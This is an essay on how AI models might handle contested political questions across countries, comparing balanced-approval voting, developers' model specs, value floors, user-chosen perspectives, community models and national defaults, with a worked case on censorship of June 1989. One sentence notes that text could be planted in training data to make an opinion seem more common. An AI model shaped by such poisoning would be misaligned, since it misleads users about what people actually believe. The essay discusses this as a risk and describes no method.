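The participants in the American test lived in one country, could say what they thought, and fell into two large groups. These advantages are often missing in disputes between nations. Stray mentions research in which models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Giving every user the same answer seems fairer, but it doesn't settle what that answer should be.

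Equal approval would give Armenians as much weight as Azerbaijanis, although Armenia has about 3 million people and Azerbaijan about 10 million. But a developer would first have to decide who the sides are. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that if n people are divided into k sides, every like-minded group of at least n/k people should be represented. With 13 million people and two sides, a group needs 6.5 million members, so Armenians are not guaranteed representation. With five sides, a group needs 2.6 million, so they are. The roughly 100,000 Armenians who fled Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 are among the people most affected by the question, but they would be guaranteed representation only if there were about 130 sides.

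Disputed facts are a bigger problem. The researchers tested only disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect equal approval to favour accurate answers, because each side will object to the other's misleading claims, but they have not tested this.

A standard of equal approval could easily fail if one side has never heard the facts. Suppose a government has hidden a massacre from its citizens. An accurate answer would strike many of them as foreign slander, so a vague answer might get more equal approval from the two sides. Stray warns that someone could plant text in a model's training data to make an opinion look more common than it is. A government that controls schools and television could make the opinion more common among its citizens.

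A developer could avoid some of these errors by using evidence to settle questions of fact and approval only for questions of value. An assistant would then state that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, regardless of how Russians rated the answer. On whether Ukraine should give up land for peace, it could seek an answer that both sides approve of equally. Even then, both sides might dislike every answer. Stray suggests that the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side.

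Honest ratings would be hard to gather in countries where people fear punishment for their opinions. The researchers suggest that models could eventually replace some survey participants. But models were a poor substitute for people in the study by Yao and colleagues, so people would still have to check the results.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, encourages models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". OpenAI ranks its rules from hardest to easiest to override: root rules, which are fixed, then system, developer and user rules, and finally guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, so users and developers can explicitly switch it off.

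OpenAI (2025) makes a stricter commitment in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, promising that localizing its consumer products will never override a rule above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. It therefore could not choose to make the French ChatGPT argue for France. But this promise, like those in the company's localization policy, does not cover a chatbot that a ministry builds on an OpenAI model.

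OpenAI gives outside developers more freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That safeguard fails where a government blocks rival assistants. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user's question assumes a disputed claim.

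Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 also makes balance a default that businesses can switch off. Under this default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones, much as a professional who serves the public would. Anthropic tests for equal treatment by giving Claude pairs of requests from opposite political sides and comparing the answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* objects that the companies' own tests cover only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, use no human judges, and do not define "balance" rigorously.

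The companies differ more in how they explain the values they keep. OpenAI says it does not want its models to choose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality". Anthropic wants Claude to have ethical values of its own and admits they are not fully neutral.

OpenAI and Anthropic both make moral commitments. OpenAI's include human rights, privacy, human control of AI, participation in civic life, and users' freedom to explore ideas. Anthropic's include honesty, human oversight of AI, and respect for people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Someone who thinks that families should make those decisions, or that nobody should question a religion, would not consider either list neutral.

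These commitments still leave room for a wide range of views. An assistant that followed either company's principles could help a monk defend obedience to his abbot, or a monarchist defend the king. But it would have to refuse to help a government persecute their critics.

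## Can one assistant combine local values with a common minimum?

An assistant can combine local values with a common minimum, and the big companies' assistants already do to some extent. Agreeing on the minimum is harder, and so is keeping it when a government objects. The four main designs are a fixed minimum with local variation above it, values that each user picks, a set of models from different communities, and a national default that users can switch off. Only the community models have substantial test results.

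### A floor under local values

In "Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose that assistants everywhere share a minimum set of values: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how an assistant may pursue it. An assistant that can't help within those limits would refuse.

Kazeev and Phan chose these four because developers can check each against something other than public opinion. Developers can compare forecasts with what happens and see whether a business plan produces a business. A model is honest if the confidence it expresses matches its own internal probabilities. Lawfulness means supporting predictable rules that apply to everyone, so the assistant would not help a user pay a bribe even where bribes are normal.

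They reject local majority opinion as a standard because it can keep a bad system going. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Tolerating bribes may be a sensible adaptation to corrupt institutions, but an assistant trained on that attitude would help those institutions survive. They also note that roughly nine in ten respondents in four Arab countries said people commonly get jobs through personal connections. This is weaker evidence, since people can report a practice without approving of it.

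Beyond the common minimum, Kazeev and Phan want assistants to adapt a lot to local context. An assistant asked whether a contract is enforceable should work out which country's law applies instead of assuming American law. On real trade-offs, such as individual freedom against family duty, it should present the range of reasonable views. They consider career advice incompetent if it assumes everyone is an individualist.

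The floor excludes less than they think. They say it keeps an assistant from endorsing caste segregation, but an assistant could help a family find a spouse of the same caste without lying, breaking the law or doing the job badly. They also say that no external benchmark settles questions about gender roles. By their own test, that would make many disputes about gender roles legitimate trade-offs, yet they count misogyny as a violation of the floor. A floor that included equal rights would exclude caste segregation and misogyny more directly, but it would be more controversial.

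The common minimum is also not technically fixed, so it lasts only as long as whoever controls the model wants to keep it. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes an earlier method, CoSA, that lets a developer adjust a model's safety requirements during use, without retraining.

### Is the floor one culture's values renamed?

Diplomats and scholars had much the same argument over the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned its drafters against a list of rights based only on Western European and American values. The United Nations adopted the Declaration in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia abstained after objecting to the right to change one's religion. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

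But the drafters were not all Western. Peng Chun Chang of China resisted basing the rights on God or nature, so that people with different philosophies could accept them. Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings". The dispute over freedom of religion was among Muslims as well as between Muslims and the West. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, used the Quran to defend the same freedom that Saudi Arabia opposed.

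Rawls shortened the list in *The Law of Peoples*. His minimum includes the right to life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and the equal application of the law. It leaves out democracy and full freedom of speech so that a country like his imaginary Kazanistan could accept it. An assistant with this minimum would have to refuse to help a government enslave a minority, but it might not have to tell citizens what their government had done. By contrast, Kazeev and Phan's minimum requires accuracy but doesn't include freedom of religion.

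Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence of the common minimum comes from a particular tradition. They reply that accuracy depends on reality, no matter who first valued it. This reply works well for accuracy but less well for competence, because they judge success by the user's own goal. If a daughter using the assistant wants one career and her parents want another, the assistant would judge success by her goal. Someone who thinks the family should decide would call that a Western value, with some justification.

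The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the common minimum short and to publish the reasons for each item. It is a weaker reason to have no minimum, because the people a minimum protects are often a minority within the culture that supposedly rejects it.

### Values that the user picks

*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, proposes letting users choose an assistant's values. It opens with a user who asks what she should think about restricting gender-affirming care for minors. An assistant that has noticed her support for transgender rights might give her the best case against restrictions without telling her that it has chosen a side for her, or that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines.

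The essay argues for a visible menu of political perspectives. In a prototype built on Google's Gemini, the user first gets a neutral answer and can then ask for one from a named perspective. Other versions would show two perspectives side by side, or have users choose one before they start. Political groups could help write the perspectives, which might prevent caricatures. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that asking a model to speak for a group can produce stereotypes or outsiders' views of it.

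*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* makes the more modest suggestion of labeling individual claims with the value behind them, such as "Security frame" or "Equity frame", and letting users ask for opposing frames in pairs. Users would notice these labels more easily than a setting they chose months ago.

National identity could be one option on such a menu. A Brazilian who wanted an assistant that argued from Brazil's constitution could have one without imposing it on her neighbour. This answers most of the objections about minorities and dissidents, as long as people can choose from the menu freely. A government could still remove perspectives or demand a list of the people who had chosen a banned one.

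The main worry is that users will sort themselves into closed camps. People trust an assistant more when it agrees with them, so many would probably choose one that did. However, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which Democrats and Republicans each preferred their own side's answers to the other side's, but liked neutral answers best. Undisclosed personalisation could also put users in camps without their knowledge.

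There is little direct evidence either way. The prototype came without a user test, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes the effect of offering several chatbot personas as understudied. Until someone tests this, giving the neutral answer first and asking again for each new question seems safer than a permanent setting, because users would have to see the other side before they could opt out of it.

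### Many models from many communities

A menu changes only a model's instructions. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) instead adds small models, each trained on text from one community, to a large general one. When a user asks a question, the small models each write a comment. The large model can then summarise all the comments, use the one that best fits a chosen perspective, or combine them to match a population. For the last of these, it works out how likely each answer is after reading each comment, and averages the results:

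d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ,

where dᵢ is the set of probabilities after reading community i's comment and wᵢ is that community's weight. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 90% after one community's comment and 20% after another's. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined probability is 69%. With equal weights it is 55%. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a lot of power, even if each community writes its own model.

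The researchers tested the method with six small models trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. On international opinion surveys, it brought the large models' answers an average of 14.9% closer to those of each country's respondents. The gain was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), probably because the small models' training text was mostly American. The answers of a Llama 2 version without post-training moved slightly further from Nigerian opinion.

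Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures brought answers for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7% closer, and adding an Asian model brought answers for Japan and India 5.2% closer. Answers for unrelated countries stayed about as good. This is the best evidence that a developer can add a neglected group without retraining everything. But one model for all of Africa is very crude, and a Kenyan might feel that it reflects little of Kenya.

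The small models' comments must also pass through the large model to reach users. On average, its final answer reflected only 51.2% of those comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material that none of the small models had supplied. The large models tested are old, and current ones may be more faithful. Even so, a community that built its own small model would want to check what reached users.

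Communities may be able to afford models that reflect their own values. *VASTU* (2026) found that small models trained for particular Reddit communities recognised what those communities valued better than general models did. But deciding what makes a good post in a history forum is much easier than deciding what a nation values.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes institutions for a world with many such models. Communities would write their own layers of values on top of shared models, and members could leave, or copy a layer and change it. Independent auditors would check whether a layer upheld the values it advertised. The researchers think some central control over safety rules is acceptable, but that a central definition of the good life would become paternalistic or authoritarian. They admit that few such institutions have been tried at scale.

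The right to leave protects adults better than children. One of their examples is a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" that a parent could buy from an educational charity. The parent can switch packages, but the child being taught history with one can't. *Modular Pluralism* also acknowledges that if membership is open, a hateful group could train a model too. Someone would have to exclude such groups, and would need something like a value floor to decide which ones.

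### A national default with an off switch

A country could also give its assistant local defaults, publish them, and let each user turn them off. The planned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates is partly like this, because the standard version would remain available. But Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI is designing the local version for the government's own use. The chairman of G42, OpenAI's partner, is a brother of the country's president and also the national security adviser. A citizen who prefers the standard version at home might still have to use the local one to deal with a ministry.

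Users can switch off a value that is a user-level default in ChatGPT, but they can't switch off the same value if a ministry writes it into the instructions for its own chatbot, because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks those instructions above the user's. The two chatbots could give identical answers until a user objected to that value.

Even a switch that really turns off local defaults helps only people who know about it. A fair version would show users when the defaults are on, list them in plain language, and let users compare answers to their own question with and without them. Most people would probably leave the defaults on, so the government or company that wrote them would still have considerable influence.

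| Design | Who sets the values | What a dissenter can do | What a government can forbid | Two users from different countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value floor | The developer sets the floor; local norms apply above it | Challenge the floor publicly or use another assistant | Accurate answers, though forcing false ones breaches the floor | Both get the same facts and a range of views |
| User's choice | The user, from a menu that others write | Pick another perspective | Perspectives it dislikes | They agree on one or compare two |
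| Community models | Each community, and whoever sets the weights | Leave, or copy a model and change it | Particular communities' models | One answer draws on both communities, but may omit parts |
| National default | A government or developer | Switch it off, if the operator allows this | The off switch, or content under either setting | Someone decides whose default applies, or both switch off |

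None of these proposals reports a test with people from different countries working together. Suppose a Korean and a Japanese student write a joint report on the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese people call Takeshima. If each had an assistant with a national default, they might bring conflicting claims to the report, each presented as fact. The common minimum handles this best because it lets the assistant state who controls the islets and who claims them, and then set out both cases. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest arbitration between assistants with different values, but arbitration is poorly suited to resolving factual disagreements.

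### A question about June 1989

In June 1989 Chinese troops fired on protesters and bystanders in Beijing, killing hundreds and possibly thousands. Suppose a student there asks an AI assistant what happened, but the law forbids the assistant to mention the killings. Kazeev and Phan's view of how it should respond depends on what else the law requires.

| What the law demands | What the assistant or developer should do |
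|---|---|
| Omit the killings | Omit as little as the law allows and tell the student that the law limited the answer |
| Omit the killings and don't mention the omission | Publish a general description of the country's legal limits |
| Give the official account if the assistant answers at all | Decline to discuss the subject |
| Give the official account, with no right to decline | No answer meets the floor, so the developer must obey or leave the country |

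Democracies also require some omissions. European law can make search engines remove links about a person, and Kazeev and Phan don't expect AI companies to leave Europe over this. They do consider false statements unacceptable. OpenAI promises to notify users when ChatGPT omits something, so the student would at least know there was something to look for, but its policy doesn't cover what happens if a government bans the notice.

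China's national standard makes it difficult for an assistant to decline some questions. A question about June 1989 probably belongs in the bank of questions that a model must refuse, but one about the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, could belong in the bank that it must mostly answer. An assistant could then say that bad weather and policy mistakes caused serious food shortages and leave out the deaths, which would badly mislead a student even though every word was true.

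Whether the student can tell that something is missing therefore matters more than the line between omission and falsehood. A smooth partial account hides the gap that a plain refusal would show her. If the law bans notices but allows silence, the assistant should refuse rather than give a summary that leaves out the deaths, even though a refusal looks less helpful.

The other designs do little to help her. Choosing a different political perspective should not change the answer to whether soldiers fired, and the law still applies if she turns off a national default. A community model written by victims' families could include that answer, but a licensed service would have to remove it. She might be able to run an open model on her own phone, which Albergotti expects governments to find hard to control, but a Chinese model might already have the official framing built in.

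A foreign developer also has to decide whether to stay. If it leaves, the student loses its help with medicine and mathematics as well as history, and may be left with only assistants that follow the official line. This is a good reason to accept omissions she can see, but a poor reason to tell her that nobody died, because she would have more cause to believe it from a foreign assistant she trusted on everything else.
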